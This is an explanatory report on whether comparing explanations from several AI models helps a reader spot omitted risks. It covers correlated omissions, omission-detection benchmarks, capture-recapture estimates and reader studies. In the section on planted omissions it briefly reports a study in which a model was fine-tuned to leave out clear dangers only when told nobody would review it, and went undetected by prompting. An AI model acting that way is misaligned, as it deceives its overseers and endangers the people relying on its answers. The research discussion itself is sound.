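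The closest measurement of overlap comes from a related task, finding errors in a text. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 deliberate errors. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed 65, compared with about 54 if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.3. Two separate reviews by Claude both missed 86. Adding GPT-5.4 therefore helped more than adding a second review by Claude, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors rather than from the difference between the models.

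Both models were much worse at noticing missing content than false statements. Claude's reviews found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request, found 58% and 21%. These numbers are approximate because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Claude's results also varied widely, from 56 errors in one run to 29 in another.

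### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Explaining a plan is an open-ended task, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' answers to open-ended requests resemble each other. In the study, 25 models each answered 100 such requests 50 times. The requests came from a large collection of real ones, and about a quarter asked for an explanation of a concept. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from many companies compared it to a river.

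Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Answers to the same request in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, so it's unclear whether people's answers would be more varied.

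The objection is sound, and it applies even more strongly to explanations of a plan. Two accounts of the change to chloramine could differ only in a warning about lead and still be rated very similar. Counting ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and found that 80.5% of the answers included a river. Another 23 comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers, and most of the rarer ones appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. If risks follow the same pattern, AI teachers that each pick the main risk will mostly pick the same one, while teachers that list several will be more likely to include one that the others leave out.

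Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request in five ways on twelve topics, including asking the model to answer as a poet known for unexpected imagery. All five raised the measured diversity of the answers. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas, adjusted for how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that increase could have been chance. Rewording might increase how often teachers mention a point that a few already make, but there is little evidence that it would produce a point that none of them would have made otherwise.

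### How to measure shared omissions

No published study appears to have asked several models to list the hazards of the same system and then counted the hazards they all missed. No study appears to have measured how often several models omit the same decisive factor when they explain something to a lay reader, either. IatroBench comes closest, but its eleven medical actions are too few for a reliable estimate.

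The results of a suitable experiment would fill a table with a row for each decisive factor and a column for each teacher. Here is an invented example for the water plan.

| Decisive factor | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from old pipes | Omits | Omits | Omits | Shared omission |
| Danger to dialysis patients | Mentions | Omits | Omits | One-sided mention |
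| Growth of bacteria that feed on ammonia | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | No omission |

The factors would have to come from a source other than the teachers, because otherwise the table would leave out any factor they all overlook. Investigations of past failures would be a good source, since they identify what turned out to matter. The researchers would need to disguise famous cases, or the teachers might recognise the disaster and name its cause.

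Each teacher would explain the same plan to the same kind of reader several times, within the same word limit. Graders who didn't know which teacher wrote an explanation would mark whether it mentioned each factor. The share of teachers that omit a factor estimates its difficulty. The share of factors that two teachers both omit can be compared with the share expected if their omissions were independent. Repeated explanations would show whether a teacher omits a factor by chance or nearly every time.

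The researchers could then ask each teacher about the factors it omitted. A teacher that answers correctly had the knowledge but didn't use it, so a question from the director could have brought it out. Repeating the experiment with an expert reader or a longer word limit would show how much of the omission comes from simplifying. The researchers should also include some plans without the danger, to see how often teachers raise false alarms.

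The table would need many rows to show whether two teachers tend to omit the same factors. Suppose each teacher omits 20% of 200 factors. Both would omit about 8 of the same factors if their omissions were independent, and about 27 if their omissions had a correlation of 0.6. With only eleven factors, the expected overlaps are 0.4 and 1.5, which are too close to tell the two cases apart.

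## How can two explanations be compared for what is missing?

A second explanation can serve as a partial checklist for the first, because any claim that appears only in the second might be something the first left out. The director needs a way to separate differences in content from differences in wording, and then to find the few content differences that matter.

### A procedure for comparing explanations

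The comparison has four steps:

1. Split each explanation into single claims, so that each could be true or false on its own.
2. Match the claims that mean the same, even if the wording differs.
3. Sort the rest into contradictions, where the teachers disagree about the same matter, and one-sided mentions.
4. Suppose that each remaining claim is true, and ask whether it would change the decision.

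Here are two invented explanations of the water plan. Teacher A writes:

> The plan replaces chlorine with chloramine, which forms fewer harmful by-products. Chloramine is one of the cheaper options, and it stays active longer in the pipes. The change will take three months.

Teacher B writes:

> The utility would disinfect its water with chloramine instead of chlorine. This would reduce by-products at low cost. Staff would need training to handle ammonia, and the change would take six weeks. In homes with old lead pipes, chloramine can make lead dissolve into the water unless the utility adds a corrosion inhibitor.

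| Claim | Teacher A | Teacher B | Result | Would it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloramine replaces chlorine | Yes | Yes | Match | |
| By-products fall | Yes | Yes | Match | |
| The cost is low | Yes | Yes | Match | |
| Time needed | Three months | Six weeks | Contradiction | Probably not |
| Chloramine stays active longer | Yes | No | One-sided mention | Probably not |
| Staff need training | No | Yes | One-sided mention | Probably not |
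| Lead can dissolve from old pipes | No | Yes | One-sided mention | Yes |
| A corrosion inhibitor can prevent this | No | Yes | One-sided mention | Yes |

The explanations differ in five of the eight rows, and the two differences that matter both concern lead. The director now knows to ask how many lead pipes the city has and whether the plan includes a corrosion inhibitor.

The explanations have to be matched by meaning. A search for the word "pipes" would find it in both, although Teacher A mentions them only to praise the plan. Sentences also have to be split into separate points, because Teacher B's last sentence contains both a danger and its remedy. If Teacher A had mentioned the corrosion inhibitor without saying what it was for, someone matching whole sentences might conclude that both teachers had covered the danger from lead.

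When it is unclear whether two claims mean the same thing, the director should leave them unmatched. A wrong match removes an omission from the table, whereas a missed match only adds one more difference to check.

A language model can do the splitting and matching, but different models may produce different tables. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models label answers to mental-health questions, for instance by whether an answer suggested seeking medical care. The models' agreement averaged 0.118 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One pair gave the same label for medical care on only 16% of the answers. A single model can also be inconsistent. When Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, repeated a model's checks of converted database code, the result changed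 on 16.2% of the items, even with the model's randomness set to zero. The director can guard against false matches by having the model quote the two sentences behind each match, then reading the quotes.

### Most differences don't matter

Good teachers leave out different harmless details. Suppose the plan has 40 true but unimportant details, such as the make of the pumps, and two teachers each include ten of them at random. On average, the two explanations share 2.5 of these details (10 × 10 ÷ 40) and each includes 7.5 that the other omits. The director therefore sees an average of 15 harmless details per plan that only one explanation mentions.

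Decisive differences are much rarer than harmless ones. Suppose, as before, that 30% of plans contain a decisive factor, each teacher omits it 20% of the time and r is 0.6. Then 1,000 plans produce about 38 decisive factors that only one teacher mentions and 15,000 harmless ones, so about one difference in 390 matters. If the director spends two minutes on each difference, checking takes half an hour per plan and 13 hours per decisive difference.

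Filtering software could reduce the work. Suppose it discards 95% of the harmless differences and keeps 90% of the decisive ones. About 750 harmless and 35 decisive differences remain, so one in 23 is decisive, and the director spends about 45 minutes to find each decisive one. But the filter also discards about four decisive differences. If the filter is a language model, it may discard the lead for the same reason that Teacher A left it out.

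Models also disagree about what is important unless someone tells them how to judge it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked two leading models to grade the importance of details in medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Their agreement was only 0.18 on the same scale from chance to perfect. With written criteria it was 0.66, though that comparison also used a different pair of models and a different set of details. Before reading the differences, the director could write similar criteria, such as whether anyone could be hurt and whether the utility could reverse the harm.

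False alarms can make a checker useless even if it misses little. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of chip designs and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs, which it describes as the failure most likely to make such a reviewer unusable. It recommends combining different models, or simulating the circuit to settle their disagreements, rather than asking one model repeatedly.

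### Can software find an omission in one explanation?

Language models have been surprisingly bad at finding what is missing from a text, even when they are also given the full original. This is a reason to doubt the simpler method of giving a model one explanation and asking what it omits. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The score, out of 100, fell when a model failed to list a missing line or listed one that wasn't missing.

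Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the code. Three of the models also took a reversed test, where they had to find lines the researchers had inserted, and all scored at least 86. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to find a single missing sentence about lead.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate parts of a text to each other, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports their explanation but doesn't help the director, who would have to know where the gap was to mark it.

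These models are far behind today's, and newer scores are scarce. In June 2026 the benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, which collects benchmark results, lists a May 2026 entry in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program to compare the texts. That entry scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 44.7 on code. A program can easily find a line missing from an otherwise exact copy, but it would be little use on the two explanations of the water plan, which share no sentences.

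Fox and colleagues studied omissions in texts with different wording, focusing on software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. They built 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for one fact that they had removed, added or altered, and gave other models the transcript and a note to judge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight ways of setting up the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the faulty note from the good one when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact had been removed. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among judges did not make them usable for detecting omissions.

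Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note, rather than asking it what was missing. Doing this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Doing it in a single request caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial products, reports that the single request caught 58.9% of the omissions graded critical. Both versions missed omissions when the note restated the fact elsewhere, much as a mention of a corrosion inhibitor could hide the absence of the lead.

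The result helps explain why a second explanation is useful. Instead of asking what Teacher A left out, the director can use Teacher B's claims to ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether Teacher A says that lead can dissolve. But Fox and colleagues' judges had a transcript that contained every missing fact. The director has only Teacher B's claims, so this check misses anything that both teachers omitted.

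Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar gap between open and closed questions. They gave models a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list every word that fit. Models were also poor at reviewing such answers. They flagged answers with a wrongly added item 30 percentage points more often than correct answers, but those with a missing item only 9 points more often, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

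The models in these tests answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared. That happened only because a simple rule determined what belonged on the list, and there is no such rule for what a director needs to know about a water plan.

Programs trained specifically to detect omissions have had modest results so far. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that one such classifier, which worked with GPT-4o, was right 64.5% of the time about whether a mental-health chatbot's replies omitted something.

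### How an overall rating can hide an omission

How a grader scores an explanation can matter as much as who the grader is. In IatroBench, Gringras scored the same medical answers twice, once against a list of critical actions (the structured evaluation) and once with the primary judge's rubric. The structured evaluation found a harmful omission in 551 answers, but the primary judge gave 477 of these (86.6%) an omission score of zero.

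The rubric was largely responsible, because it capped the score at 1 out of 4 for any answer that gave the user "at least one concrete, actionable path forward". For the patient who needed a schedule for reducing a sedative, the judge gave a zero to all five answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which left out the schedule and referred the patient to a prescriber or an emergency department. Two physicians who graded 100 answers with the same rubric agreed with the judge about as closely as they agreed with each other, so a more careful grader would probably not have solved the problem. The choice of judge model still had some effect, since Google's models scored omissions more leniently than Anthropic's under identical rubrics.

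By the same standard, an explanation that didn't mention the lead but advised the director to consult a water engineer would look adequate. Anyone comparing explanations should therefore record each factor separately instead of judging whether an explanation is good enough overall.

### Cross-model perplexity

Another automated method measures how surprising one model finds another's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, published in March 2026, calls this cross-model perplexity. The second model doesn't write anything. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and at each word or part of a word (a token) it calculates the probability p that this token would come next. For an answer of T tokens:

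Cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p)

If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.005, the perplexity rises to 20. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as a likely error.

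The paper tested seven small models in various pairs. It measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. On a large multiple-choice test, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The difference was smaller on mathematical word problems, where the averages were 0.62 and 0.58.

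The method fails when both models make the same error, because the second model assigns the wrong answer a high probability. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B on trivia questions with a supporting text. The two were almost equally accurate, and the score fell to 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The method can also penalise a correct answer for unusual wording.

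Having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched worked better than perplexity on every test. For pairs of models that differed in accuracy by more than five percentage points, this method scored 0.90 on the mathematical problems, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. It takes more computing, but it suits the director, who already plans to ask for a second explanation.

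However, perplexity would not reveal that Teacher A's explanation omits lead. Every sentence in the explanation is normal for a text about chloramine, so its perplexity under a second model would probably be low.

### Estimating what neither teacher mentioned

The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If most of the second group already have marks, the population is probably small.

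Suppose one teacher lists 12 factors, another lists 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second teacher found 8 of the first teacher's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the factors there are, its 10 factors are two-thirds of the total, which is therefore 15. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ factors with m in common:

Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The teachers have named 14 different factors between them (12 + 10 − 8), so the estimate is that one remains unseen.

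*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method's use in software to Harlan Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial defects to a program and counting the share that testers found. In 1973 Basin instead used two testers and treated the first one's discoveries as the marked animals, which is the same calculation as for two teachers. Stephen Eick and colleagues were the first to apply the method to inspections, in which several people read a design document separately before they meet. Eick's team did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. This was a weak check because the inspectors could not know about defects they had all missed.

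Later studies used documents with known defects and found that the estimates were usually too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. Briand and colleagues took inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA and divided the inspectors into many different smaller groups. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimates could be large. A director with two teachers has only half that many.

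#### Why correlated omissions make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that a factor on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If some factors are hard, both teachers tend to list the easy ones. The lists then overlap more than the formula assumes, which lowers the estimate.

Suppose there are 100 factors, each of two teachers omits 20, and the correlation r between their omissions is 0.6. On average, 13.6 factors are missing from both lists and 73.6 appear on both. The formula then gives an estimated total of 80 × 80 / 73.6, or about 87. The two lists together contain 86.4 factors, so the estimate implies that about half a factor is missing, when the true number is 13.6. If the omissions were independent, 64 factors would appear on both lists and the estimate would be exactly 100.

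Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. For two teachers, its simplest form takes the number of factors found and adds half the number of factors that only one teacher mentioned. In the example with 100 factors, it gives 92.8, which still misses more than half of the unseen factors. For the lists of 12 and 10, it gives 17 instead of 15. No formula of this kind can account for a factor that every teacher is certain to omit, because such a factor has no effect on the lists.

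#### Small lists and matching errors

The estimate is fragile when the lists are small. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the basic formula as biased for small samples and uses a corrected one, which would give 15.9 for the same two lists. A matching error can have a similar effect. If the director overlooks one match, so that only 7 factors seem to be on both lists, the estimated number of unseen factors rises from 1 to 2.1. One false match lowers it to 0.3. In the experiment that supplied Briand and colleagues' data, two people merged the inspectors' lists because inspectors sometimes described the same defect differently.

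The director also has to decide what counts as a factor. If trivial details such as the make of the pumps count, the formula would mostly estimate how many of those are missing. Counting only decisive factors may leave just two or three. Whenever one teacher's list contains everything on the other's, the formula estimates that nothing is missing. In the example of Teachers A and B, A mentions no decisive factor, so m is 0 and the formula gives no estimate.

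The same problem arose when *Context Engineering* (2026) retrospectively applied the method to a project in which people and AI tools worked together. One review had found no errors and the other had found 12. A common correction, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, gave an estimated total of 12. That is the number already found, and the estimate would have been the same however many errors both reviews had missed.

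Other researchers have used related formulas to estimate what hasn't yet appeared in one model's answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) bases its estimate on the number of meanings that appear only once when a model answers the same question repeatedly. If a director asks a model 20 times for the main risk and two risks come up only once, the chance that the next answer contains a new risk is about 2 in 20. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a similar method to estimate how much of a model's knowledge hasn't appeared in its answers. These estimates could help the director decide when to stop asking the same teacher, but they can't detect a risk that would never appear in that teacher's answers.

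No study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate how much several AI teachers' explanations left out. Even for software inspections, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) concluded that most research had evaluated the formulas and that there was too little experience of using them. The estimated number of omissions is best used as a warning. If it is high, the teachers have probably missed something, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that they haven't.

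### Testing a comparison with planted omissions

The director can find out how well a comparison works by planting omissions. A tester takes pairs of explanations that both mention a known decisive factor, deletes that factor from one explanation in some of the pairs, and runs the comparison without revealing which pairs have changed. The comparison's recovery rate is the share of deleted factors it brings to the director's attention. The unchanged pairs show how often it raises a false alarm. If it recovers 45 of 50 planted omissions, the true recovery rate is probably between 79% and 96%.

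Removing a fact completely is hard. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still present somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who deletes the sentence about lead would also have to delete any mention of corrosion control. The tester should leave that mention in some of the explanations to see whether it misleads the comparison.

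Planted omissions may also be easier to find than real ones. Briand and colleagues report this objection to Mills's use of artificial defects. *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial bugs hid how often its reviewers missed real ones, and it recommends using real defects where possible. The tester could therefore include explanations in which the teacher itself left out a decisive factor.

A harder test would include a teacher that systematically leaves out risks. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to omit clear dangers only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten ways of prompting the model failed to distinguish it from a normal one.

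A high recovery rate shows only that the comparison works when one of the teachers mentions the factor. If each teacher omits 20% of decisive factors and r is 0.6, both omit 13.6% and only one mentions another 12.8%. If the comparison recovers 90% of that 12.8%, the director still misses 14.9% of decisive factors. Even a perfect comparison would miss 13.6%.

The tester can also delete the same factor from both explanations to see whether the capture-recapture estimate of unseen factors rises. In the earlier example, this leaves lists of 11 and 9 factors, with 7 in common. The deletion adds one unseen factor, but the estimate rises only from 1 to 1.1.

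## Do people notice and use the differences?

People tend to underestimate how much an account leaves out, even after being warned that it is incomplete. A second explanation can correct this only if the reader notices what it adds and acts on it. Few experiments have given people several AI answers to the same question, and those that did mostly tested contradictions rather than omissions.

### What readers miss in a single account

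In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw this version, and others saw one of two pruned versions, each with only three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

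Students who saw the full tree attributed a total of 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but on average they attributed 14%. The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

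| Group | Given to "all other problems" | Needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second pruned tree | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which slightly understates the difference in their figures. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, although only 16 mechanics saw it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

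The instructions had told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. A similar note at the end of an AI teacher's explanation, saying that the plan may carry other risks, probably wouldn't help the water director much. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several reasons for the effect and found that the main one was availability. People tend to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind, and causes that nobody has named come to mind less easily.

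In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. If explanations work the same way, leaving out the lead would hide one of the plan's risks and make the whole plan seem safer.

Expertise may not protect readers of AI summaries either. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. The researchers suggest the summaries left out critical details.

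Readers do better when they know what kind of gap to look for. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024), 27 online workers rated answers to questions such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. Some answers covered several viewpoints equally, some mentioned several but developed only one, and some gave only one. Each worker saw only one version of each answer. Workers gave lower ratings for diversity and balance to answers that lacked those qualities, and the effect was small to medium.

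In a companion study, 96 workers rated answers that were either correct or contained factual errors. The errors made no meaningful difference to their ratings. One false answer recommended a region of Spain for its Malbec wine, which the region doesn't produce.

The result for missing viewpoints is encouraging, but the task made them easy to notice. Łajewska and colleagues asked participants directly about diversity and balance, and had deliberately made the flaws obvious. Most people also know that a political scandal has more than one side, whereas the director has no such reason to expect an explanation of disinfectants to mention pipes.

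### Several answers to the same question

An online experiment with 252 people in the United States and Britain came closer to the director's situation. Participants read one, two or three passages from a fictional AI assistant about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. They then answered three questions about the subject and rated the AI's ability.

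Average scores for understanding were about the same whether or not the passages agreed. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were correct and which came first, people who read conflicting passages scored slightly higher (by 0.13 standard deviations) and rated the AI's ability slightly lower (by 0.16 standard deviations). The higher scores appeared with two passages but not reliably with three.

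The researchers then reweighted their results to estimate what would happen with AIs that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every accuracy level, people who read two passages understood more than people who read one, while people who read three did no better or did worse. This is a reason to be careful about giving the director five full explanations, even though adding teachers makes it more likely that one will mention a danger.

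Some participants said they dealt with the conflict by stopping to think harder about what they were reading. Others chose the passage that seemed more fluent or logical, or that matched what they already believed. Among those who read three passages, some went with the majority, and one felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Any of these shortcuts could make a director dismiss the only teacher that warned about lead.

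The experiment tested contradictions, not omissions. The researchers had first collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers and sorted their differences into types. In some pairs, the answers reached the same conclusion but gave different supporting details, or one gave more. These differences are close to one-sided mentions, but the researchers chose to test conflicting conclusions because they expected those to affect readers most. They also edited the passages to contain equivalent details. A reader can hardly overlook that one passage names Britain and another Germany, but nothing in Teacher A's explanation points to the missing lead. The benefit may therefore be smaller for omissions, and one simple question about Nobel prizes can't show how much smaller.

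People can also overlook contradictions within one short answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions helped, but something else about those questions may explain part of the difference, because the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions and they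 occurred in the answers to only three questions.

Explanations also made participants less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, they said they would ask one 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. That matters for the director, who may learn about the lead only by asking.

The links to sources worked somewhat like a second account, because they usually led to accurate and relevant information. When answers came without an explanation, the links reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The sources may not explain all of that difference, since more careful people may have been more likely to click. A director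 may often leave an optional second explanation unread, so it would be safer to show its extra claims beside the first explanation.

### Explanation methods that disagree

Researchers in explainable AI have studied a related problem, which they call the disagreement problem. Their software estimates which inputs most affected a model's prediction, such as an applicant's income in a loan decision, but different methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. According to *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues (2022) often met such disagreements at work but had no efficient way to make sense of them.

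Experts may not agree on which explanation to believe either. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) compared five methods for explaining predictions about students in online courses. The methods systematically disagreed about the same students and models. University professors found the explanations useful for deciding what to do, but disagreed about which to trust. Swamy also interviewed 20 learning scientists about inconsistent explanations. She treats the inconsistency mainly as a fault to remove, so the thesis proposes models that are easier to interpret from the start and tests a training method meant to make explanations more consistent.

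Kathirgamanathan and colleagues instead show users the disagreements. Their software displays several explanations of one model side by side, and users check the conflicts against what they know about the subject. Three specialists who tried it found it helped them avoid trusting predictions too much. The one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble relating the different kinds of explanation to one another. Three people are too few to establish a benefit, but that difficulty matters for the director, who would have less expertise than any of them.

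The director has one advantage over these users. When two methods give different main reasons for the same prediction, the users have to work out which to believe, if either. But if one teacher mentions staff training and another mentions lead, both can be right, so the director only has to decide whether to check for lead.

### Warnings that don't register

A teacher can mention a danger without changing what the reader believes. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied what happens when a user states something false while asking a language model for help. Models often corrected the user indirectly, such as by calling the statement "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", or mixed the correction with praise.

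The researchers tested these answers on 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant read five answers to a student who wanted search terms for studying a false statement. Depending on the group, the answers contradicted the statement explicitly, contradicted it indirectly, affirmed it before contradicting it indirectly, or only affirmed it. Participants rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading. They believed they were judging the quality of the study suggestions, and they had to list three search terms, so they presumably paid most of their attention to something other than the correction.

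Only explicit corrections reliably changed the minds of English and German speakers. Both groups rated the false statement as inaccurate 29% of the time after an indirect correction. After an explicit one, English speakers did so 47% of the time and German speakers 44%. Chinese speakers reliably changed their minds only after answers that first affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly. The Chinese participants were also more educated, so language may not explain the difference.

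The length of the answers probably contributed, since they averaged about 47 lines and only two or three of those contained a correction. The director would read in much the same way, looking for what the plan does and what it costs. If Teacher B wrote that "older plumbing may respond differently to the new disinfectant", the director might read past it. Software that matches claims might still record that Teacher B mentioned the danger, even though the director learned nothing from it.

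When readers overlook many warnings, a second teacher can help even if both teachers mention the danger. Suppose each teacher omits the lead 20% of the time, their omissions have a correlation of 0.6, and the director notices only half of the warnings. The director learns of the lead 40% of the time with one teacher and about 62% with two, because two teachers usually provide two chances to notice the warning. If the director noticed every warning, the second teacher would add much less, raising the chance from 80% to 86%. The calculation assumes that missing one warning doesn't make the director more likely to miss the other, but a hurried reader might easily miss both.

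### Does agreement reassure readers too much?

When neither of two correlated teachers mentions a danger, the director should become only slightly more confident that there is none. Readers would be falsely reassured if their confidence rose more than the correlation justifies. No published experiment appears to have measured whether this happens with AI teachers.

Some participants in the Nobel experiment read several passages that agreed, which gives a hint of how agreement affects readers. Of the participants whose first answer differed from the AI's, 14 of 15 adopted its answer after reading one passage, and 40 of 42 did so after reading two or three that agreed. Almost everyone followed a single passage, so agreement could add little. Of the 16 people who started with the right answer and then read two or three passages that all wrongly said Germany, 15 switched to Germany.

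People who read several passages rated the AI's ability lower than people who read one, even when the researchers reweighted the results to represent an AI that is right 98% of the time, whose passages would nearly always agree. This is some evidence that agreement between passages doesn't falsely reassure readers. But the participants knew that all the passages came from one AI, so they had little reason to treat agreement as independent support. Matching explanations from three different companies' AIs might seem far more convincing.

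Explanations can raise people's confidence without good reason. In the study by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to a correct answer raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.6 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Adding one to a wrong answer raised it almost as much, from 4.9 to 5.5. If each further explanation has a similar effect, three favourable accounts of the water plan would make the director more confident whether or not they all left out the lead.

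Newspapers are an older example of sources that leave out the same things. Slovic and colleagues report a 1979 study by Combs and Slovic of two newspapers on opposite US coasts, in Oregon and Massachusetts. Diabetes killed about 39,000 Americans a year, roughly twice as many as homicide. Yet in the issues studied, the two papers together reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. Across 41 causes of death, the two papers' counts of reported deaths had a correlation of 0.97. A reader who compared the papers to find what one had left out would have learned almost nothing about diabetes.

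The public's beliefs resembled the newspaper coverage. People estimated nearly four times as many yearly deaths from homicide as from diabetes. The newspapers may not have caused this, since editors may choose stories that match what their readers already find important. The study also didn't record whether people had read more than one paper. People were often very sure of such judgements. In a related experiment, when participants put the odds at 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73% of the time.

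Experts can also overlook a connection between safeguards that seem separate. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because their control cables ran too close together. Slovic and colleagues list this kind of oversight as one way experts become overconfident. A link between two AI teachers, such as similar training text, would be much harder for a director to see than cables that run close together.

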